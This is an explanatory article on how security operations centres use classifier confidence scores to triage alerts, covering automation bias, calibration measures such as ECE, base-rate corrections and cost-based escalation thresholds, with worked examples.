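# Confidence scores in security alert triage, and automation bias in the analysts who use them

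## What a confidence score is and what a security analyst does with it

A confidence score is a number or label, such as 0.92 or "high", that software attaches to an output to estimate how likely that output is to be right. Spam filters and programs that read X-rays produce such scores. In computer security, the output is usually an alert that some network activity looks like an attack. A security analyst receives the alert and has to decide whether to act on it.

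Security tools flag far more activity than analysts can investigate, so a confidence score helps an analyst choose where to start. But an analyst can also accept the score as correct and stop investigating, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

Most of these analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates security alerts. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports that a SOC typically has two to ten staff and often runs around the clock. Some organisations run their own SOC, while others pay an outside provider, whose analysts watch many customers' networks at once and know each of them less well.

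### From log entry to closed alert

Every computer, firewall and cloud account keeps records of what happens on it, such as logins, programs starting and connections to other machines. Security staff call these records telemetry. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioner accounts of large companies recording tens or hundreds of billions of events a day. Because there are so many, software checks them first. Some of this software uses detection rules, which are conditions written by a person, such as one address trying many ports in a short time. A rule either fires or doesn't. Other software uses classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, usually after training on past examples, and can give a score along with the category. When a rule fires or a classifier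 flags something, the software produces an alert.

Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe what happens next at Sophos, a security company that runs a SOC for other firms and employs two of the three. Their sample alert is titled "Unfamiliar sign-in properties". Its record lists the log events behind it, the accounts or machines involved, the customer, the rule that fired and a severity of 0.75. That number is a hard-coded value, not a confidence score. Severity ordinarily grades how bad a threat would be if it were real, not how likely it is to be real.

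The confidence score comes from AACT, a classifier that learned from analysts' past decisions. Its inputs include how often analysts have investigated alerts of the same category, both at this customer and at all the others, and what they did with recent alerts about the same account. From these it estimates the probability that a Sophos analyst would put the alert into an investigation. The score therefore indicates whether an attacker is present only as well as the analysts' decisions do, which is why the paper lists mislabelling by analysts as a limitation.

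If the score falls below a set level, the system closes the alert before anyone sees it. The rest go into a queue in order of priority. An analyst who opens one sees a "threat score" from 0 to 10 and, below it, the factors that produced it. One alert in the paper has a threat score of 9.2 because analysts had investigated a high share of similar alerts, both at that customer and elsewhere.

An analyst then triages the alert, which means reviewing it for the first time and either closing it or escalating it for deeper investigation. Triage at Sophos takes from about 1 minute (5th percentile) to about 16 minutes (95th percentile). If an alert looks like a real threat, it goes into an investigation with related evidence, and the customer receives the file with suggested fixes. Most alerts are closed instead. Of about 1.2 million alerts in a six-month Sophos dataset, 161,886 (13%) went into an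 investigation. Many other SOCs divide the same work into tiers: tier-1 analysts triage alerts, tier-2 analysts investigate those that tier 1 escalates, and tier-3 analysts do forensics and look for threats that no tool flagged.

Both kinds of triage error do harm. Escalating harmless activity uses up the limited time of the people best able to find real attacks. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) says that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. Dismissing a real attack lets it continue. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, cites IBM's 2025 figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, though that figure covers breaches of every origin, not only those missed in triage.

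The two mistakes also differ in how likely anyone is to notice them. When a tier-1 analyst escalates something harmless, a colleague or the customer soon finds out and says so. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. Nothing returns it to the queue unless the attack becomes visible some other way. Intezer, which sells an automated triage product and so has a commercial interest in the point, likewise argues in The Hacker News (2026) that missed threats never surface among alerts that nobody investigates, so nobody corrects the rules that missed them.

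Sophos checks for wrongly closed alerts by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, spread across categories. Over six months of live use, AACT removed 61% of alerts from the queue, and Sophos estimates from the sample that it wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation. In all but two cases, the same security event had set off other alerts that reached analysts. Turcotte and colleagues trace both exceptions to alerts that human analysts had mislabelled. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, but few SOCs could produce a comparable number for the alerts their staff close by hand.

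### Counting right and wrong answers

A verdict is the category that a tool or a person assigns to an alert, such as malicious or benign. To turn a score into a verdict, someone has to pick a threshold, the score at or above which the tool or the analyst takes a given action. For example, a SOC might treat every alert that a classifier scores at 0.8 or above as malicious.

| | Really malicious | Really benign | Total |
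|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.8 or above, judged malicious | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Scored below 0.8, judged benign | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 40 benign alerts judged malicious are false positives. The 20 malicious alerts judged benign are false negatives. Precision is the share of alerts judged malicious that are malicious, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of malicious alerts that the classifier judged malicious, here 80 out of 100, or 80%.

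Raising the threshold to 0.9 would generally remove some of the 40 false positives and add to the 20 false negatives. Choosing between models can involve the same trade-off. At a threshold of 0.5, one model Turcotte and colleagues tried had a precision of 82% and a recall of 75%, and another had 79% and 78%. They chose the second, which had higher recall, because a missed attack costs the business more than a wasted review. The verdict also doesn't show how close a score was to the threshold. For example, alerts scoring 0.79 and 0.81 get opposite verdicts.

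"False positive rate" has two meanings. Ndichu and colleagues give the formal definition, the share of benign alerts that someone judged malicious, which in the table is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. Practitioners often mean the share of alarms that turn out to be benign, which is 40 out of 120, or 33%. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an analyst used the term in this second sense when saying that 99% of the SOC's alarms were false positives.

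Even then, the tool may not have been at fault. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs, who distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, from benign triggers, where the rule matched exactly what it was written to match but the activity was legitimate. For example, one customer sold folding tables, and each sale of a "drop table" set off the alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command for deleting data. Interviewees attributed most of what they called false positives to benign triggers. Vendor data show a similar pattern. SC Media reported that the security firm Arctic Wolf counted 71% of its customers' alerts between May 2024 and April 2025 as false alarms, often set off by routine acts such as a change to a firewall rule. Real attacks can be even rarer than these figures suggest. *True Attacks, Attack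 Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, measured the alerts of one working SOC, and according to Ndichu and colleagues, only about 0.01% of its daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

Benign triggers make a score harder to interpret. A classifier can correctly match a pattern to known attacks and give it 0.95, but the analyst may still be right to close the alert because the activity is harmless.

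### The same alert, two analysts

Suppose a machine on a company's network has been probing ports on dozens of others, as an intruder does when looking for a way further in. The classifier labels this activity malicious with a score of 0.92. Dana and Luis each get the alert.

Dana reads the score, thinks 0.92 is high, and escalates the alert. Luis reads the same score and moves the alert to the top of his list. Then he looks up the source address in the company's equipment register. The address belongs to the server that the security team uses to scan for vulnerabilities, and the team's calendar shows a scan for that night. He closes the alert with a note.

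Luis weighed the score with other evidence, while Dana treated it as a verdict that ended the inquiry. Moosmann and colleagues showed analysts in a European SOC a real alert of this kind, with 2,034 logged events over four hours from an internal scanning server. They classed it as trivial for an analyst who has the context and as relevant for one who doesn't.

Now suppose that the address belongs to a receptionist's laptop. Both analysts correctly escalate, and their tickets may read much the same. Only Luis would have acted differently if the facts had been different. A SOC therefore can't easily tell from its records which way its analysts use scores.

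A better classifier wouldn't remove the need for Luis's check, because some relevant information never reaches the classifier. According to *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (2026), alerts tend to arrive as separate events with little sign of what caused them, and analysts have to work out what happened from system logs, network traces and audit records. Sometimes the missing fact isn't in any log. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees saw a flood of unusual diagnostic traffic and asked the networking team at the next desks, who didn't know the cause. Somebody had installed a new security tool without telling the SOC, and the tool was producing the traffic.

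Luis doesn't have to give every alert the same effort, and with thousands a day he can't. If he spends less time on an alert because its score is low, he is still weighing the score. A SOC may even decide to let scores act as verdicts for some alerts, as Sophos does when AACT closes them without an analyst seeing them. But Sophos chose the threshold with an error rate in mind and keeps checking a sample. Dana's private rule that 0.92 is enough wasn't based on an error rate, and nobody checks a sample of the alerts it decides.

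Analysts seem to work in both ways. When Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, 58% said they process alerts based on their knowledge of normal network activity, and 47% said they go by the alert's severity rating. Respondents could give both answers, and the sample is far too small to generalise from.

### Automation bias and related terms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Early research, largely on pilots and cockpit systems, distinguished two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. Dana made one when she escalated the scan, and she would make another if she closed a real intrusion because the tool had labelled it benign. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it and so nobody looked.

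The way SOCs work exposes them to omission errors. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) asked 444 practitioners what triggers a response from their team. Alerts from software on individual computers were the most common trigger, at 86%, compared with 63% for evidence staff found while hunting for threats on their own initiative.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, but it concerns the analyst's attention rather than the decision. A complacent analyst watches an automated system too little because it seems reliable. The two overlap in practice, and some researchers treat them as one phenomenon.

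Over-reliance and under-reliance are easier to count. Over-reliance is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. An experimenter who knows the right answers can tally both, then ask whether the over-reliance came from automation bias or from weighing the evidence and getting it wrong. The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target may be a case of under-reliance. A newly installed detection tool caught the malware and raised an alarm, which the company's Bangalore SOC passed to its Minneapolis SOC, where nobody acted. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the tool. Staff had also switched off its ability to delete malicious files automatically.

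### How far SOCs now use AI

Security products have used classifiers for years, but the range of AI tools available to analysts has grown quickly. The SANS Institute, a training organisation, published Crowley's survey in June 2026 with commercial sponsors. It reports that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools and that 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The other 43% use the tools without an agreed procedure for checking the output. The most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's product without customising it. Crowley considers an analyst who trusts a tool a bigger risk than a bad tool.

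Surveys by vendors, who sell the products in question, give figures in a similar range. Darktrace's 2026 survey found that 77% of organisations use generative AI somewhere in their security tools, 67% use supervised machine learning (the kind of training that produces most classifiers) and 67% use AI agents. A Dropzone AI survey, reported in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, found that 39% had AI in full production and that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated. In such surveys, "AI" can mean either a chatbot that drafts incident reports or a classifier that scores alerts. None of these percentages measures how many analysts work with a confidence score on the screen.

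In a separate SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, covered in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year, and 9% of all practitioners said it had misled them more than twenty times. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, told the site that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats or rank vulnerabilities, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an alert is a real attack.

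## How scores are produced and when they match reality

Analysts need to know what a tool calculated before they can decide how far to rely on its score, because security tools show different quantities on similar-looking scales.

### What a 90 means on four tools

Suppose four tools each attach a 90 to the alert about the receptionist's laptop.

The first tool is a classifier that outputs a probability. It combines features of the activity, such as the number of ports probed, into a raw number z, which can be any positive or negative number. It then applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts z to a number between 0 and 1. A z of 0 becomes 0.50 and a z of 2.2 becomes 0.90. The sigmoid guarantees that the score looks like a probability, but only data on outcomes can show whether 90% of alerts scored 0.90 are malicious.

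The second tool is a random forest, a collection of a few hundred decision trees. Each tree learned a series of yes-or-no questions from a different random sample of past alerts. If 270 of 300 trees vote "malicious", the score is 0.90. Some versions average the trees' probabilities instead of counting votes. The score measures agreement among the trees, and because they learned from overlapping data, they can all agree and be wrong. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) warns that investigators may read a forest's output as the true likelihood of a crime, although forests are often overconfident or underconfident.

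The third tool is an anomaly detector, which learned what normal activity looks like and measures how far new activity departs from it. Its score has no fixed upper limit and is not a probability. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion detectors, tested one called Kairos on 179 stretches of recorded activity, four of which contained an attack. With a cutoff of 100, Kairos flagged all four and one harmless stretch. With a cutoff of 5.037, the highest score on a set of harmless data, it flagged the same four and 38 harmless ones. Only the cutoff changed, not the scores, so a score of 90 that was unremarkable under the first cutoff would have been extreme under the second.

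The fourth tool shows a vendor's risk score from 0 to 100. Such a score may combine the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do and the importance of the machine, so 90 could mean a near-certain attack on a minor laptop or a doubtful one on the payroll server. *VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) describes a small neural network for screening network traffic that has separate outputs for the probability of an attack, its type and its severity.

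When a SOC sorts alerts from all four tools into one queue by score, it is comparing numbers in different units. Language models that describe their confidence in words add another kind of score.

### Checking scores against outcomes

A tool's scores are calibrated if, for every value p,

P(malicious | score = p) = p.

If the scores are calibrated, 80% of the alerts scored 0.8 are malicious, 30% of those scored 0.3 are malicious, and so on. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use a slightly different definition, based on the classifier's confidence in whichever category it picked. Under that definition, a malicious score of 0.1 becomes a benign verdict with a confidence of 0.9, so an analyst has to know which number is displayed.

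Few alerts share exactly the same score, so in practice people group nearby scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with the share of its alerts that were malicious. The result is a reliability table. Here is one for the 1,000 alerts from the earlier example, 100 of them malicious, with invented figures for the individual bins:

| Score range | Alerts | Average score | Attacks implied by the scores | Actual attacks | Share malicious | Gap |
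|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 700 | 0.05 | 35 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 25 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 21 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 120 | 0.90 | 108 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 219 | 100 | | |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of alerts in each bin:

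ECE = (0.70 × 0.04) + (0.10 × 0.27) + (0.05 × 0.42) + (0.03 × 0.50) + (0.12 × 0.23) ≈ 0.119.

On average, the scores differ from the actual attack rates by about 12 percentage points. In this table they are too high in every bin, and together they predict 219 attacks when there were 100. The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap, here 0.50. An analyst who trusted a score of 0.7 would expect more than three times as many attacks as that bin contains.

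Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bins begin and end, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low can cancel out within a bin. It also gives the most weight to the fullest bins, which in a security operations center (SOC) usually hold low-scoring, harmless alerts rather than the alerts an analyst most needs to get right.

### Correcting the numbers

Three common methods correct a classifier's scores without retraining it. All of them need correctly labeled alerts that the classifier didn't train on, with the same mix of activity as the alerts it will score in use.

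Temperature scaling divides z by one number, T, before applying the sigmoid. To find T, a program tries different values on the held-out alerts and keeps the one with the lowest log loss, a penalty that rises steeply for confident mistakes. A benign alert scored 0.99 has a log loss of 4.6, for example, while one scored 0.60 has a log loss of 0.9. If T is 2, a score of 0.90 has its z halved from 2.2 to 1.1 and becomes 0.75. A score of 0.50 stays the same whatever T is, because its z is 0. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct the middle row of the table, where a score of 0.50 should be 0.08.

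Platt scaling replaces z with az + b and fits a and b on the held-out alerts. Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). With a = 1 and b = −2, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.12 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.55. These are closer than the original scores to the observed 0.08 and 0.67, but adjusting only a and b can't match every row.

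Isotonic regression sorts the held-out alerts by score. Wherever a higher-scoring group contains a smaller share of attacks than the group below it, the method merges the two groups and gives them their combined share. It repeats this until the shares never fall as the scores rise. If the 0.6 to 0.8 row had contained only 1 attack in 30 alerts, its share would have been lower than the 4 in 50 of the 0.4 to 0.6 row, so the method would have merged the two rows and scored all 80 alerts at 5 in 80, or about 0.06. Because isotonic regression doesn't assume a formula, it can fit distortions that Platt scaling can't, but it needs more labelled alerts, or it will fit chance patterns in the sample. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) used Platt scaling for a simple linear classifier and isotonic regression for a random forest.

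Labelled attacks are scarce in a SOC. In the SOC that Yang and colleagues measured, only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from true attacks. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 alerts would contain about one alert from a true attack, which is too few to calibrate confidence scores.

The choice of correction method can matter a lot. In *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to detect malicious Android apps and corrected its scores using 200 held-out apps. On malware types included in the training data, its ECE was 0.101 without correction, 0.099 after temperature scaling and 0.031 after Platt scaling. This may be because Zhu and colleagues weighted benign and malicious examples differently in training. Santillana notes that such weighting adds a constant to z that temperature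 scaling can't remove. Platt scaling can remove it by adjusting b.

Much of the current interest in these methods goes back to Guo and colleagues. Research from 2005 had found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-category tasks, but Guo and colleagues found that the much larger networks of 2017 were overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1. In one run, this late stage cut errors on new images from 29% to 27% while making the probabilities less accurate. In their tests, temperature scaling largely corrected the overconfidence on most datasets.

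Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, recount that Minderer and colleagues found better calibration in image classifiers newer than Guo's. Hekler and colleagues' own tests on a still newer generation found underconfidence, the opposite of Guo's result. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 86.2% of images correctly but had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. Calibration also varies widely among intrusion detectors. *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) compares several on benchmark data and reports ECEs from below 0.001 to 0.077, the highest belonging to a neural network. Someone therefore has to check a tool's calibration, rather than assume that the tool is overconfident because it uses a neural network or well calibrated because it is new.

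### A calibrated tool can still be useless

A tool that gave every alert a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because 100 of the 1,000 alerts are malicious. But its scores would not help an analyst decide which alerts to open first. The tool in the table is far more helpful despite its much worse ECE, because 67% of the alerts in its top bin are malicious, compared with only 1% in its bottom bin.

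The constant tool lacks discrimination, the ability to give attacks higher scores than harmless activity. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Santillana applied Platt scaling to Kitsune, a well-known anomaly detector, and measured an AUROC of only about 0.61 on a benchmark where other methods reached 0.98. Platt scaling couldn't have improved this result because, in ordinary use, it keeps alerts in the same order. Temperature scaling also preserves the order, while isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two alerts.

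A SOC that uses scores only to order its queue can tolerate poor calibration if the scores separate real threats from false alarms well. Calibration also matters once anyone treats 0.9 as "nine times out of ten".

Even when a tool does well on both counts, its scores describe groups of alerts rather than individual ones. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) observes that a calibrated model can give the same score, 0.7, to an easy case and a hard one. In the earlier vulnerability scanner example, Luis would have been right to close his alert even if 92% of alerts scored 0.92 were malicious, because he knew something that put his among the other 8%.

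A tool can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for one type of alert. Suppose it scores 100 alerts at 0.8 and 80 turn out to be malicious, so the score matches the overall rate. Half of the alerts concern malware, and 49 of those 50 are malicious. The other half concern unusual sign-ins, and 31 of those 50 are malicious. The score should have been 0.98 for malware and 0.62 for sign-ins. For an analyst who works only on sign-ins, the tool is overconfident, and the overall reliability table does not show this.

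A low overall ECE can hide poor performance, especially on rare attack types. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) tested classifiers on CICIDS2017, a public benchmark in which about 83% of the traffic is normal. The best single classifier had an ECE of 0.003, but its recall on rare attack types, such as botnets and web attacks, averaged only 75%. Recall doesn't measure calibration, but the result shows that a classifier with a near-zero ECE can still miss many rare attacks. A SOC with enough labelled alerts could use a separate reliability table to check calibration for each alert type.

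### Why calibration decays in security

A correction fitted to March's alerts may fail in June if the alerts have changed. Santillana tested this kind of change on CICIDS2017, a dataset covering five days of staged attacks. When the days were shuffled together, nearly every method separated attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly, with an ECE of 0.001 or less. Santillana then kept the days separate and tested the detectors on later traffic, which included a family of attacks absent from their training. ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 for every method. Discrimination suffered less, although the best AUROC was only 0.73. At an ECE of 0.40, scores are off by an average of 40 percentage points, so an analyst can infer very little from a score of 0.90.

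Simple arithmetic could have adjusted the scores if only the share of attacks had changed, but that adjustment assumes attacks of each kind still look the same. The study is a single-author preprint based on staged traffic, so its exact figures may not carry over to a working SOC.

The gap between the two tests also casts doubt on many published results. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) explains that shuffling puts pieces of the same attack into both the training and the test data. In its sample of UNSW-NB15, another public benchmark, a single field in the network packets separates attacks from normal traffic with an AUROC of 0.989 because of how the test network was set up. A detector can score very well by learning such quirks. *Meta-Quantum Ensemble Framework for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2026)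 reports ECEs of 0.0016 and 0.0004 on two datasets, but values this low are probably best cases.

Moving a tool to another network can be as disruptive as the passage of time. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews several studies in which detectors performed poorly on traffic from a network they hadn't trained on. Scores can shift even when the verdicts remain correct. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) set a confidence threshold of 0.988 for a language model classifying traffic from one dataset, then tested the model on 2,000 samples from another. The model's probability for the correct label never exceeded 0.866, even on samples it classified correctly, so a customer who kept the original threshold would have accepted none of those correct verdicts.

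A correction that helps with known kinds of malware can make scores worse on new kinds. Zhu and colleagues also tested their network on types of malware that they had left out of both training and calibration. On these, the uncorrected scores had a lower log loss than any of the corrected scores. Accuracy on an even mix of benign and malicious apps was 58% without correction and 49% after Platt scaling. The network did poorly even without correction, so this is stronger evidence about corrections applied to a failing detector than about corrections in general. Similarly, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved one model on clean images but increased its ECE on badly degraded ones.

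In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested sixteen combinations of Android malware classifier and confidence score on 30 months of apps, up to December 2024. They retrained the classifiers each month on 400 newly labelled apps. Good scores would place most of a classifier's mistakes among the apps with the lowest confidence. Checking 400 apps a month at random would have found 11.7% of the mistakes, while checking the 400 with the lowest confidence found between 17.2% and 30.6%, depending on the combination. Even the best combination left more than two-thirds of the mistakes among the apps that weren't checked.

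High-confidence verdicts weren't always more accurate either. DRMD, the classifier with the best detection performance, got 13% of its most confident 1% of verdicts wrong, compared with a typical error rate of about 8% over all verdicts. Detection performance fell over time for every classifier on this dataset, though on three older datasets it mostly held steady or improved. On one of the older datasets, the DeepDrebin classifier got better at detecting malware while its confidence scores became worse than chance at identifying its mistakes. A SOC that tracked only detection performance would have missed the decline in the confidence scores.

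To notice such decay, a SOC needs to know how its alerts turned out. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a control chart that signals when outcomes stop matching scores. The chart needs only the scores and the outcomes, so a SOC could use it on a vendor's product without access to its internals. But true labels for malware usually arrive late, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out, and alerts that an analyst closes may never get a reliable label. A SOC that learns outcomes only for escalated alerts can fill in the high-scoring rows of a reliability table but has to guess at the rest. Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that its system would have closed, which helps to fill in the low-scoring rows.

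The labels may also be wrong. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that standard correction methods assume each example has one certain label. In the malware data that Herzog and colleagues used, an app counted as malicious if at least two antivirus products flagged it, and the dataset left out apps that only one flagged. Antivirus products also change their verdicts over time. SOC labels are also ambiguous, since one analyst may record a benign trigger as a false alarm and another may record it as a correct detection. Scores fitted to such labels predict what the labellers will decide, as with Sophos's classifier.

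Attackers can adapt their activity to look benign, a difficulty most forecasters don't face. *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (Li, 2021) describes 24 Android malware detectors, built by combining four existing detectors with six calibration methods. The detectors' uncertainty estimates helped when the data had shifted, but deliberate evasion could make the calibration methods useless. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that activity is harmless when an attacker may have worked to produce that score.

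## From a score to a decision: base rates, costs and other evidence

Suppose Luis gets an alert that a file server is copying a large amount of data to an outside address at two in the morning. A classifier scores it 0.92. The vendor calibrated the classifier on a set of alerts, half of them malicious, and 92% of the alerts it scored 0.92 in that set were real attacks. In Luis's SOC, only about 1% of alerts are malicious. The right decision depends on that 1%, on how much harm each mistake would do, and on any evidence Luis can find that the classifier didn't use.

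### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious, regardless of score. People often ignore it when they interpret a test result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive. So do 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

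Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are malicious. If D is the share of malicious records that set off an alarm and F is the share of harmless records that do, Bayes' theorem gives

P(intrusion | alarm) = 0.00002 × D / (0.00002 × D + 0.99998 × F).

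If a detector catches every malicious record and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of the malicious records, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do. He thought nobody would bother to respond if only 2% of alarms were real, and he doubted that detectors could reach one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records while still catching at least half of the intrusions.

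Overall accuracy hides all of this. On Axelsson's network, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.998% of the records.

Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were subjective. Yang and colleagues later measured base rates at an American supercomputing centre, using 115 million alerts from one network monitoring tool over four years. They linked 0.01% of the alerts to true attacks, counting only attacks that succeeded. At least another 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers. So the base rate was one in 10,000 if "malicious" means a successful attack and more than one in four if it includes failed attempts. A SOC has to know which definition a tool's training labels follow before it can choose a base rate for the tool's scores.

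### Correcting the score

Axelsson's argument is about error rates, which testers measure separately on malicious and harmless activity, so it doesn't apply to every confidence score. Luis has to correct the classifier's score for the 1% base rate only because the vendor calibrated it on a different mix of cases. If the vendor had calibrated it on live alerts from Luis's SOC, the score would already include the base rate, and he would be wrong to lower it.

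The correction is easiest in odds, which are the probability that an alert is malicious divided by the probability that it is benign. A score of 0.92 means odds of 0.92 / 0.08, or 11.5. Half of the vendor's alerts were malicious, so the odds before scoring were 1, and the classifier's evidence raised them by a factor of 11.5. In Luis's SOC the odds start at 1/99. Multiplying by 11.5 gives 0.116, which is a probability of 0.116 / 1.116, or about 10.4%. For any pair of base rates,

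corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds from the live base rate / odds from the calibration base rate).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula. It assumes that only the base rate differs between the vendor's data and the SOC, so malicious alerts look the same in both, as do benign ones. The assumption about benign alerts is doubtful in triage. The vendor may have used ordinary traffic as its benign examples, while every benign alert in Luis's queue was suspicious enough to trigger a rule. In that case, a score of 0.92 is weaker evidence than it was in the vendor's data, and 10.4% is too high.

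The result also depends heavily on the base rate. If one alert in 10,000 were malicious, an alert with the same score of 0.92 would have about a 0.1% probability of being malicious.

### From a probability to an action

A 10.4% chance of an attack doesn't sound like much, but Luis may still have good reason to escalate. Let C_FP be the cost of escalating a benign alert, C_FN the cost of closing a malicious one, and p the probability that the alert is malicious. For now, suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Escalating then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and closing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Escalating is at least as good when

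p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is 1/11, or 9.1%. Luis should escalate the alert, even though it is probably harmless. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can be right to refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate.

The threshold applies to the corrected probability, not the score on Luis's screen. With a 1% base rate, the displayed score has to be about 0.91 before the corrected probability reaches the 9.1% threshold. An alert scored 0.85 would look alarming but still fall below it.

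Luis's alert only just passes the threshold, so small changes in the assumptions would reverse the decision. If 0.8% of alerts were malicious instead of 1%, the probability would be 8.5% and he should close it. The formula also assumes that whoever receives an escalated attack recognises it. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated investigation tools, tier-2 analysts detect roughly 85% to 90% of real attacks. At 85%, escalating prevents less harm, so the threshold rises to 10.5%, just above the probability for Luis's alert.

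The ten-to-one ratio is also an assumption, and few SOCs could quantify the harm from either mistake. A false alarm also does more harm when investigators are busy, because each needless escalation delays a real one. Even so, a rough ratio that the whole team has agreed on is better than letting each analyst use their own.

Different actions need different thresholds. Suppose the copying will finish before an investigator can look at it, so Luis has to choose between disconnecting the server and letting it run. Disconnecting it wrongly would stop a department's work and do half as much harm as a miss. The threshold for disconnecting is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 33%. At a probability of 10.4%, Luis shouldn't disconnect the server, but he would if he read the displayed 0.92 as a 92% probability.

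### Adding evidence the tool didn't have

Before escalating, Luis searches the change records, where IT staff log planned work. He finds an entry for moving backups from that server to a new storage provider that night. Suppose such an entry exists for 50% of benign alerts of this kind but only 10% of malicious ones. An entry is therefore five times as likely if the alert is benign, so Luis divides the odds by five. They fall from 0.116 to 0.023, a probability of about 2.3%, and he can close the alert.

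Finding no entry would also have been evidence. An entry is missing for 90% of malicious alerts and 50% of benign ones, so the odds that the alert was malicious would have risen by a factor of 1.8.

| What Luis takes into account | Probability of an attack | Escalate? (9.1%) | Disconnect? (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as displayed | 92% | Yes | Yes |
| Score and base rate | 10.4% | Yes | No |
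| Score, base rate and a matching change record | 2.3% | No | No |
| Score, base rate and no change record | 17.3% | Yes | No |

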